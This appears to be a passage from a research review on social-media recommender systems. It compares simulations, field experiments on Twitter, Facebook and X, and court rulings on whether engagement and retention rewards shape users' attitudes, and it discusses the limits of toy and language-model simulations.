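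A simulation's result can also come from the formula chosen for its recommender. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) uses a feed that favors posts matching users' interests, and warns that this choice could itself create echo chambers, in which people mostly hear views like their own. The study therefore checks its results by varying the weights and the size of the feed. Simulations that use language models are also difficult to repeat exactly. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild an earlier echo-chamber simulation, and considers exact agreement with the original unlikely because a language model's answers vary and the company that runs it may change the service.

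*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz et al., 2026) checks part of its simulation against an experiment with people. The researchers gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and tried to increase engagement with reliable news by inserting news posts. News accounted for 1.1% of users' actions with an unmodified feed, 7.6% with two inserted posts and 12.0% with four. Relative to the amount of news added, these gains were similar to those in the human experiment.

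The largest effect came when the researchers moved the two inserted posts to the first and third positions, and news accounted for 40.8% of actions. The human experiment didn't test this change in order, only the insertion of news, and a language model that processes all 40 posts at once may respond to their order differently from someone scrolling on a phone. The study also measured engagement with news, not polarization, so it doesn't test the findings about divided networks.

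### Retention and social outcomes in one simulation

The simulations that model return visits in the most detail do not include a society, and those that include one train their recommenders on other rewards or without any reward.

| Simulation | What can change | What the recommender is trained on | Social outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | Strategies, ties | Rewiring requests or cooperation | Share of cooperators |
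| Lucherini and colleagues (rebuild of Chaney and colleagues) | Choices, available items | Past choices | Similarity between users |
| Chavalarias and colleagues | Opinions, ties | Next share | Negativity, division, influence |
| Li, Dong and colleagues | Choices, items shown | Past choices, with a second policy to connect clusters | Isolated clusters of users and items |
| Zhao and colleagues | Responses, patience, return times | Return time | None |
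| Koley and Digrajkar | Ties, content, satisfaction | Next interaction | Clustering, diversity of content |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Ties, posts | Nothing (fixed rules) | Division by party, unequal attention |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Opinions, posts | Nothing (fixed formulas) | Polarization |
| Li, Wertz and colleagues | Users' actions | Nothing (random feed with edits) | Engagement with news |

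None of the simulations in the table trains a recommender on retention and also measures a social outcome. *PolicySim* (2026) already has much of what this requires, because it optimizes an intervention policy using rewards collected from 1,000 language-model users whose ties can change. Koley and Digrajkar's simulation may need only a new reward, since it already identifies users who would leave. In their model, users become more satisfied when they see posts close to their tastes and tend to follow people with similar tastes, so a retention reward would probably make the network more clustered. An experiment could estimate the size of this effect, but the model's rules for user behavior already largely determine its direction.

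## Effects measured on real platforms

Field experiments record how people react to a feed instead of relying on assumptions about their reactions. Most compare a platform's own ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Their results are consistent in showing that ranking changes what people see, but conflict on whether it changes their political attitudes.

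### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking from February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-ranked feed would have shown each of 806 American users. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because everyone rated both feeds, differences between participants can't explain the differences between feeds.

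The study's 2023 preprint gives the effects in standard deviations. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 standard deviations moves a value from the 50th percentile to the 59th, and a shift of 0.47 moves it to the 68th.

| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
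| Hostility towards a political opponent's side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Readers slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had nevertheless found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

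Readers reported that the engagement-ranked feed left them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that improve retention, and that people should come back to something that makes them feel good. The result counts against treating retention as a simple measure of how good a feed makes people feel, but only weakly, because the audit can't show which of these emotions brought anyone back.

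Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked one, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own. The amount of hostility towards the other side in the tweets stayed about the same, and so did readers' feelings about both sides. A variant that broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

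The study chose from only 20 tweets, half of which engagement ranking had already selected. A real platform could choose from far more, and people might welcome civil posts from their opponents if more were available. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and none of them used any of the feeds over time. The study measured how people felt just after reading a tweet, and those feelings may not last.

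### The Meta election studies

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US election, academics and Meta researchers randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

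This result became the main evidence that feed algorithms don't polarize people, but critics questioned what it had tested. In the weeks after the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the algorithmic feed used as the comparison, and Guess and colleagues' paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the consequences using a separate dataset from Meta. They found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021.

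In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% from 3 November onwards, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap would have been about 32% without them. If the changes had been in force for all 91 days, the same correction would give a gap of about 22%. In both cases, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The correction is rough because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently.

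Bagchi and colleagues suggest that some of the other results might also change if the experiment were repeated, but they had no data on users' opinions, so the correction reveals little about attitudes. They also cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company ended the emergency measures for the sake of growth. If that is true, Facebook was able to make its feed less misleading, but doing so conflicted with the usage metrics it wanted to raise.

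A newer Meta-backed study, which found that exposure to untrustworthy content was rare, has drawn the same objection. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that the study's control group wasn't using everyday Facebook either, and that the study counted as trustworthy any content Meta's detection system missed.

Meta also funded the 2020 study and supplied 12 co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to Courthouse News. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* describes Meta as closely involved in choosing the research questions and methods. Meta's involvement doesn't show that the findings are wrong. Bagchi and colleagues worry more broadly that researchers register their plans in advance while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company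 that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its feed.

### Reranking hostile political posts

Researchers can experiment on a feed without the platform's cooperation by changing it in the user's browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this on X with 1,256 consenting participants for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the software reordered each person's algorithmic feed to show more or fewer of them.

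The reordering changed affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than the other. Seeing the hostile posts also made people immediately angrier and sadder. Everyone stayed on an algorithmic feed, so the experiment isolates the effect of one kind of content better than a comparison with a chronological feed can.

The reranking experiment can't show how much polarization X's reward causes, because the researchers chose how far to move the posts. Estimating that would also require knowing how many more hostile posts engagement ranking shows than a similar ranking with a different reward. Milli and colleagues' audit provides part of the answer, but it compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed.

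### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of a platform's actual ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% of whom said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

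Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study what happened when people turned the algorithm on as well as when they turned it off:

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
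| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off had no significant effect on any of these views. The estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, and its p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so the experiment was precise enough to have detected a 0.12 shift back.

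The cause may be the accounts people followed, since people keep seeing posts from those accounts after turning the algorithm off. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news outlets made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

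People who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with views on policy priorities, Trump and Zelensky close to those of people who had used it all along, as would be expected if the algorithm had already influenced the long-term users. But this comparison wasn't randomized, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and more often used X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry between the effects of turning the algorithm on and off, although unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

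In the experiment, turning the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Life satisfaction depends far more on a person's job and health than on their feed, so people might still have enjoyed the algorithmic feed more.

The conservative shift may not be a side-effect of rewarding engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the ranking favored popular posts. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. A ranking that maximized engagement could have produced the shift if conservative activists were especially good at attracting replies, but a deliberate boost to conservative posts could have produced it too. The experiment compared two feeds and did not distinguish between these explanations.

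### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform | Feeds compared | When researchers measured attitudes | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Engagement-ranked and chronological | Just after each tweet | Worse view of the other side |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm on and off | During and after three months | None detected |
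| Piccardi and colleagues | X | More and fewer hostile posts | Over ten days | Changed affective polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on and off, in both directions | After about seven weeks | More conservative views if turned on, no change in polarization |

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues found no effect from turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues. Turning X's algorithm on changed opinions on current issues but did not affect polarization or party loyalty. Those opinions are probably easier to change in seven weeks than feelings about a party that someone has supported for years.

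Milli and colleagues' audit and the longer experiments also measured different outcomes, which explains much of the difference in their results. An insulting tweet can make a reader think worse of the other side for a minute without changing the answer they give in a survey a month later. Many such minutes may add up to a lasting change, but this audit can't show whether they do.

The Piccardi experiment is harder to reconcile with the two that found no change in polarization, because it was shorter than both. However, it moved only hostile posts, whereas replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, people who were switched saw less incivility but more political and untrustworthy content.

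The platform also matters. Politics took up a large part of the conversation on X, and its owner, users and feed differed from those of Facebook in 2020. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the X result to Instagram. The Meta result, in turn, does not prove that Facebook's algorithm never influenced anyone. If the algorithm had most of its influence years earlier, by shaping whom people followed, turning it off for three months could easily have had no effect. A fair test would need Facebook users who had never used the algorithmic feed, and they would be hard to find.

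### The reward itself goes untested

None of these experiments compares two recommenders that differ only in their reward. Someone who switches from X's algorithmic feed to the chronological one loses the engagement ranking, but also most posts by strangers and any adjustments the company has made for other reasons. To isolate the reward's effect, a platform would train the same model twice on the same pool of posts, for instance once on clicks and once on return visits, and randomly assign users to the two versions. Platforms run similar tests, but they mostly publish results about usage, and seldom about hostility or political views.

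The stated-preference feed comes closest to using a different reward, but its users rated tweets only once. This gave no chance for the recommender to learn from users' later behavior or for users to change in response to the recommender. The experiments therefore can't show whether a recommender that plans ahead would learn to steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

The short length of the experiments is another limitation. If attitudes responded to a new ranking as slowly as daily use does in Sigerson and colleagues' account, a ten-day experiment would capture about a fifth of the final effect and a seven-week experiment about two-thirds. But nobody has established that attitudes change at that rate. They might change faster during an election campaign, or only after years.

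### Effects that spread between users

Random assignment of individuals works well if each person's outcome depends only on their own feed. On a social network, it also depends on what other people see, share and write. Statisticians call this interference. In a simple model, a user's exposure to hostility is

exposure = a × own feed + b × share of other users with an engagement-ranked feed

where "own feed" is 1 for an engagement-ranked feed and 0 for a chronological one. The coefficient a measures the direct effect of a person's own feed, and b measures the effect of everyone else's. In an experiment, people in both groups live among the same other users, so the second term is the same for both and the experiment measures only a. If the whole platform switched, the change would be a + b. With a = 1 and b = 4, the experiment would find an effect of 1 when the true effect of the ranking was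 5.

A field trial that randomizes individual users can also overstate the effect on society, so its estimate isn't necessarily a lower bound. Suppose that b = −1 because users get bored with outrage once everyone is sharing it. The trial would still find an effect of 1, but switching the whole platform would change nothing.

Creators are probably the largest source of interference. People who received a chronological feed in the Meta study were still reading posts by creators who knew that Facebook ranked by engagement for nearly everyone else. Milli and colleagues criticize the Meta study for this and acknowledge that their own study has the same limitation. Reporting on Facebook's 2018 ranking change suggests that the effects on what creators post can be large, but that change had no control group. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that the first Meta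 studies do not directly address the best-supported criticism of social media, that optimizing for engagement gives people a reason to make divisive content.

The effects that pass between friends are a little easier to study. A platform could assign whole communities to one feed or the other, so that most of a person's contacts had the same feed. This makes the experiment less precise, because people in the same community tend to resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. If communities have m members and the correlation between two members' outcomes is ρ, the experiment needs

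1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many people as one that randomizes individuals. With 1,000 members per community and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 11 times as many. An outside team of academics could hardly recruit entire communities, so the platform would have to cooperate. Even then, a celebrity or a national newspaper would have readers in all of the communities and would respond to their average behavior. Randomizing by country or language would capture more of the creators' response, but there are few countries to compare and they differ in many other ways.

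### Courts and regulators

Courts have reached conclusions about addictive design faster than researchers running field experiments have. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at age six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Her lawyers used an internal Meta document showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

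In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about young users' safety. In August, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, but concluded that federal law and the First Amendment barred him from ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay (Source NM, 2026, *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*). The order therefore limits minors' time on the platforms but does not change what the recommender is rewarded for. Meta said it would appeal.

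In another trial, which opened on 18 August, four states alleged that Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger. The trial ended eight days later when Meta settled with 47 states, agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* puts the amount at up to $18 billion. Because of the settlement, the trial did not determine whether Meta's products had harmed children. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design, which the company can contest before any final decision.

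The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case against Meta and Google had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not its only or main cause, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts she had seen, because federal law shields platforms from liability for it. Jurors considered notifications, autoplay and endless feeds together, so their decision doesn't show how much the recommender contributed or how she would have fared if the recommender had been rewarded differently. One person's case also doesn't give an average effect for young users. Subject to appeal, the verdict establishes that the companies breached a legal duty and that the jury found the link to her harm strong enough to award damages.

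Meta blamed the plaintiff's difficult home life, and the defense questioned whether "social media addiction" is a scientifically valid idea, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). Some researchers also dispute the term, arguing that frequent use or a strong habit isn't an addiction unless people lose control over it and suffer serious consequences. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder. A feed can still make a teenager lose sleep without causing addiction, and even a valid diagnosis wouldn't prove that retention rewards were responsible. Researchers could test the effect of those rewards by randomly assigning consenting adults to recommenders with different rewards and measuring sleep and loss of control as well as return visits.

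## What a toy environment can and cannot show

A simulation makes it easy to compare two recommenders that differ only in their reward, which none of the field experiments did. But the result depends on how the programmer assumed users would respond, so it shows only that the reward has a particular side-effect if users respond that way. Running the simulation more times makes this finding more precise, but doesn't show whether real users respond as assumed.

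### One number can reverse the result

In the example of calm news and outrage, the whole result depends on one assumption. Calm news, with its return probability of 0.80, yields 5 expected visits. Outrage brings users back with probability 0.70 at first and with a higher probability, s, afterwards. The expected number of visits with outrage is

1 + 0.7/(1 − s)

which is greater than 5 only if s is greater than 0.825.

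| Return probability after the first exposure (s) | Expected visits with outrage | What a retention reward favors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.5 | Calm news |
| 0.82 | 4.9 | Calm news |
| 0.825 | 5.0 | Neither |
| 0.83 | 5.1 | Outrage |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | Outrage |

The reward is the same in every row. Discounting later visits by a factor of γ raises the threshold to 0.7 + 0.125/γ, or about 0.84 when γ = 0.9.

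The original example used an invented figure, s = 0.90. A platform could estimate s, but would need a lot of data. Suppose it finds 500 people who came back after seeing outrage, shows them more of it, and 84% return again. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 87%, so s could be on either side of the threshold.

Carvalho's conclusion about engagement maximizers also depends on his simulated users asking for new ties only to escape defectors. If contented users asked for them too, the same reward might favor cooperation.

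### Whether the measures fit

Carvalho used rewiring requests, which are requests for new connections, in place of retention. This measure has construct validity if it tracks retention. A platform could check this using its past A/B tests. Counting requests would be reasonable if the changes that raised them nearly always raised return visits too. Researchers could also run an easier test without a platform by adding a rule for leaving to the simulation, rewarding the recommender for the number of days users stay, and checking whether the recommenders still come out in the same order.

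A program also has to calculate its measures correctly, and checking this is called verification. Carvalho divides the number of requests by the number of opportunities to make one, which his thesis gives as

opportunities = steps/(1 − 1/(W + 1))

where W is the speed of rewiring. But 1 − 1/(W + 1) is the share of steps that are rewiring updates, so the formula should multiply by it. At W = 1, a run of 1,000 steps has about 500 opportunities, while the printed formula gives 2,000. At W = 4 the figures are 800 and 1,250. If the code contains the same error, his request rates are four times too low at W = 1 but only 1.6 times too low at W = 4, which would distort his plots of the rate against W. It may just be a misprint, and it doesn't affect the request totals in his tables.

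Errors like this have affected other simulation research. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, write that attempts to replicate older social simulations almost always failed, and that some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

### Missing parts

Every model leaves things out, so a list of omissions is not an objection in itself. Larooij and Törnberg use the standard of operational validity, meaning that a model's output must be accurate enough for its intended purpose across the situations in which people mean to apply it. By this standard, an omission matters only if including the missing part could change the model's answer. A researcher can often test this by adding a crude version of that part.

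| Missing from Carvalho's model | Why it could change the result | A crude test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | One person can post both a kind message and an insult | Let each user make two kinds of post, and recommend posts |
| Creators | People change what they make in order to reach more users | Let users copy whoever gets recommended most |
| Advertisers | Income depends on more than the amount of use | Cut the reward when defectors are common |
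| Leaving | Unhappy users may stop making requests altogether | Let users with low payoffs quit |

Leaving, which the model does not allow, is probably the most important of these for a question about retention. In Carvalho's society of 1,000, random recommendations drew about 2.1 times as many requests per step as recommendations of cooperators. If users could leave, and stayed more than 2.1 times as long when the recommender suggested cooperators, that recommender would draw more requests in total. A recommender trained on requests might then learn to promote cooperation. The crude test would show how strongly users have to react to low payoffs before this happens.

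### Changes in size and settings

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's settings and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Carvalho's results are concerning because the local rule left a majority of cooperators among 500 users and none among 1,000. We can't extrapolate from this to a platform with millions of users. A better test than his four training societies would be to double the number of users while keeping everything else fixed.

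He did vary the game. For five fixed rules, he mapped the results over the full range of T, the payoff from cheating a cooperator, and S, the payoff from being cheated, at several rewiring speeds. The Prisoner's Dilemma he later used (T = 2, S = −1) was the hardest case for all five. If cheating had no higher payoff than cooperating, and being cheated caused no loss, cooperators would take over without any recommender.

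Carvalho trained his recommenders only on this hardest game, arguing that easier interactions are more likely to turn out well anyway. That is a good reason for a stress test, but the results are weak evidence of how much harm the same reward would do in ordinary interactions. Many of these may be easier; for example, two people swapping recipes have little to gain by cheating.

A full sensitivity analysis requires many runs because each added setting multiplies the number of combinations to test. His model has at least seven settings: the number of users, the number of ties, selection strength, rewiring speed, T, S and the time limit. Testing five values of each gives 78,125 combinations, and running each combination 1,000 times would take about 78 million runs per rule. A trained recommender would also need retraining for every combination. Researchers can instead sample a few hundred combinations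 at random. This is usually better than changing one setting at a time, because settings interact, as selection strength and the number of ties do.

Experiments should also vary the recommender's design. When Koley and Digrajkar replaced their graph network with a simple ranking by similarity, the effect of delaying recommendations only fell from 10% to 9%. This suggests that the effect doesn't come from one particular algorithm, though both versions use the same assumptions about users.

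### Disagreement about the social good

Carvalho measures the good of society by the share of cooperators, but ranking recommenders by total payoff can give a different order. Among ten users, six cooperators with three ties each produce a total payoff of 18, while five cooperators with six ties each produce 30. His tables leave out total payoff, so readers can't check whether using it would change his ranking.

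Cooperation can harm outsiders. Firms that fix prices are cooperating, and so are trolls who organize a harassment campaign. Carvalho's model has no outsiders, so it can't represent this kind of harm.

On a real platform, it is hard even to define what is good for one user. Vendrov and Nixon argue in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* for recommenders that give people what they would want with more information and more time to deliberate. In the comments, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender wrote that they didn't know how to measure this. If recommendations based on people's stated preferences made more of them cancel their subscriptions, the engineer found it unclear whether those people's true preference was not to have Netflix.

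Another commenter described how a well-meant reward could backfire. If a platform asked people for their considered judgments, they might reject all the entertainment they thought unvirtuous, then find the service dull and stop using it. The commenter concluded that without a specific problem to fix, it is very uncertain whether a change would help or harm. Vendrov and Nixon later conceded that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was quite weak.

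A simulation can't settle disagreements about what people should value, but it can show whether those disagreements affect which recommender is best. Researchers can rank the recommenders by several measures, such as total payoff, the payoff of the worst-off tenth and the share of cooperators. If one recommender ranks first on all of them, people who disagree about the goal can still agree on the recommender. If the ranking depends on the measure, the researchers should report this instead of picking one measure and presenting it as a measure of alignment.

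### Different rules, same pattern

A model that reproduces real behavior exactly may still be wrong about its cause. In the outrage example, the first exposure changes people, and 70 of 100 users return after the first visit, 63 after the second and 57 after the third. The same numbers would result if outrage changed nobody, but seven in nine users had always liked it and returned with probability 0.90 whenever they saw it, while the other two in nine hated it and never came back. The return rate after the first visit would be 7/9 × 0.90 = 0.70. After that, only the users who like outrage would remain, so the rate would be 0.90.

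If a platform has to show everyone the same thing, the retention reward is higher for outrage than for calm news, whether outrage changes people or only drives some of them away. But the remedies differ. In the first case, a platform might penalize the recommender for changing preferences. In the second, that penalty would achieve nothing, and the platform could instead show calm news to those who hate outrage.

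To separate the two explanations, a platform could pay all 100 users to make a second visit, show them outrage again, and count how many return unpaid for a third. If outrage changes people, about 90 will return. If it only drives some of them away, about 70 will, because the group still includes people who hate it and would have left without the payment.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that such models offer sufficient explanations, not necessary ones. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from the early 1970s, in which simulated residents move away when too few of their neighbors are like them. Separate neighborhoods form even if each resident would accept a mixed one. The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to cause segregation, but not that they caused it in any actual city, where discrimination and the denial of mortgages could produce the same pattern.

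Comparing the shape of the simulated networks with that of real ones, as Carvalho suggests, would be a weak test. In his simulated society of 500, four fixed rules and one trained recommender produced networks with similarly unequal numbers of ties (variances between about 4,800 and 5,700), but the share of cooperators ranged from 39% to 68%. A close match to a real network would therefore be little evidence of which rule was at work or how well people were treating each other.

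### Calibration and a change of reward

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches data. A good match is weak evidence on its own that the model is right. Larooij and Törnberg quote the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. Researchers validate a model separately, by checking its predictions against data they didn't use to fit it. For example, they might fit the model on 80% of users and test it on the rest, or fit it on data from January to June and predict July to December.

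Carvalho did neither, and writes that he has not validated his framework empirically. Researchers could estimate some of his settings from data. The speed of rewiring could come from comparing how often people unfollow someone with how often they change their own behavior, and selection strength could come from experiments in which people play such games. The payoffs would be much harder to estimate, because a real follow has no given numerical value.

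A model can pass a validation test and still mispredict the effects of a new reward. Suppose a platform has never shown anyone outrage twice, and an analyst fits a model in which outrage brings back 70% of users every time. The model fits the logs, and it predicts the behavior of held-out users equally well because they never saw outrage twice either. It predicts 3.3 visits under a policy that always shows outrage, so a retention reward looks safe. But if the true return rate after repeated exposure is 90%, the correct figure is 8. A recommender that learned by trial and error on real users could learn to show outrage repeatedly to take advantage of this higher rate.

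The held-out data came from the old ranking, so they were only a test of predictions about that ranking. A new reward leads the recommender to show different items, perhaps in combinations nobody has seen before, and users and creators may then change their behavior. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in the 1970s that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

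A better test is to fit a simulation only on data from before a past change to the ranking, use it to predict what happened afterwards, and compare the prediction with the record. If a company did this for several past changes and the predictions were good, it would have some reason to trust a prediction about the next one, though less if that change is larger or of a different kind. Logs of randomly chosen recommendations, like those in Zhao and colleagues' data from Kuaishou, also help, but an occasional random video doesn't show how people respond to weeks of the same thing.

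A simulator's formula can also rule out a side-effect, however much data the simulator is fitted to. In Zhao and colleagues' simulator, a better immediate response always makes an early return more likely, so a recommender trained there can't discover content that people react to badly at first but keep coming back for. Koley and Digrajkar's simulator has passed more tests than most, but they still describe their percentages as illustrative trade-offs, "not literal forecasts".

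### Simulations with language models

Simulated users that read and write posts would fill one of the gaps in Carvalho's model, but they are harder to validate. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers, found in a March 2025 search, that used several interacting language-model users to represent people. In 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as asking people or another language model whether the behavior was believable. In 22, subjective checks were the only main method. None of the 35 included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary, and most relied on a single run.

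A single run can be very misleading. Someone who ran Carvalho's best engagement maximizer only once with 30 users would probably have concluded that it either saved or ruined the society, even though the average outcome was in between.

According to Larooij and Törnberg, even researchers who compared their simulations of social media with real data often checked only whether the posts read like real ones. Researchers usually build these simulations to test a ranking algorithm or a feature of the platform. Unless the algorithm uses the wording of posts, it matters more whether simulated users react to each other at the same times and in the same ways as people do. When one team tested whether an initial like or dislike influenced later users, the simulated users conformed more than people did. A simulation with this bias would overstate the effect of ranking posts by popularity. Language models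 also write more politely than people, which could make a simulated platform look less hostile than a real one would be.

The review covers an early period, and some later work is more careful, including Larooij and Törnberg's own simulation of social media. But Ye, Cao and colleagues still find that few studies check whether a result holds after small changes in design (*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, 2026).

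They demonstrate the problem with the game Carvalho used, though with different payoffs. Two language-model players played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers told them to be strategic and maximize their payoff, using a paragraph in one version and a bulleted list in another, and ran each version 30 times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, players who got the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about as large with a second model, about 36 points with a third and about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst fixed rules in Carvalho's society of 30 was 72 points. If he had used language models as users, the formatting of their instructions could have mattered more than the recommender.

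Changing how the players saw the history of the game, however, made little difference. In a second simulation, of an echo chamber with 100 users, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between users on the same side from 54% to 57%. Ye and colleagues distinguish between sensitivity to conditions that vary in the real world and sensitivity to details that exist only in the simulation. Real feeds differ in length, so an effect of length helps to establish where a finding applies. But if a result changes when the description of a simulated person is formatted as a bulleted list, the finding depends on the software.

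Users simulated by a language model may also be too alike. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most studies that have checked found that simulated users vary less in behavior than people do, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises the same concern. Too little variation can change the result even if the average is right. Suppose that after seeing outrage once, every user returns with probability 0.825. Outrage and calm news then both lead to 5 expected visits per user. If half the users instead return with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.70, the average is still 0.825, but the expected number of visits with outrage rises to 9.2. The retention reward then favors outrage, because the more loyal half of users makes most of the visits.

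### What toy models are good for

According to Larooij and Törnberg, a model can be useful either by being realistic, with careful calibration and validation, or by being so simple that people can understand exactly why it produces its result. They doubt that language-model simulations can do either, since these are hard to validate and to understand. Their defense of simple models draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued that simple assumptions matter more than realistic detail when the goal is to understand a basic process.

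Toy models can show that an effect is possible. Before Carvalho's experiment, it wasn't obvious that a recommender could learn to change how people treat each other just by suggesting new neighbors. His results make the effect worth looking for on real platforms, but they don't show how large it would be there.

Toy environments can also refute general claims, because one counterexample is enough. The outrage example refutes the claim that maximizing return visits must give people what they originally wanted. Carvalho's engagement maximizer that recommended cooperators refutes the claim that rewarding engagement must work against cooperation. These refutations hold even if no real platform resembles either model, because both claims are about every possible system.

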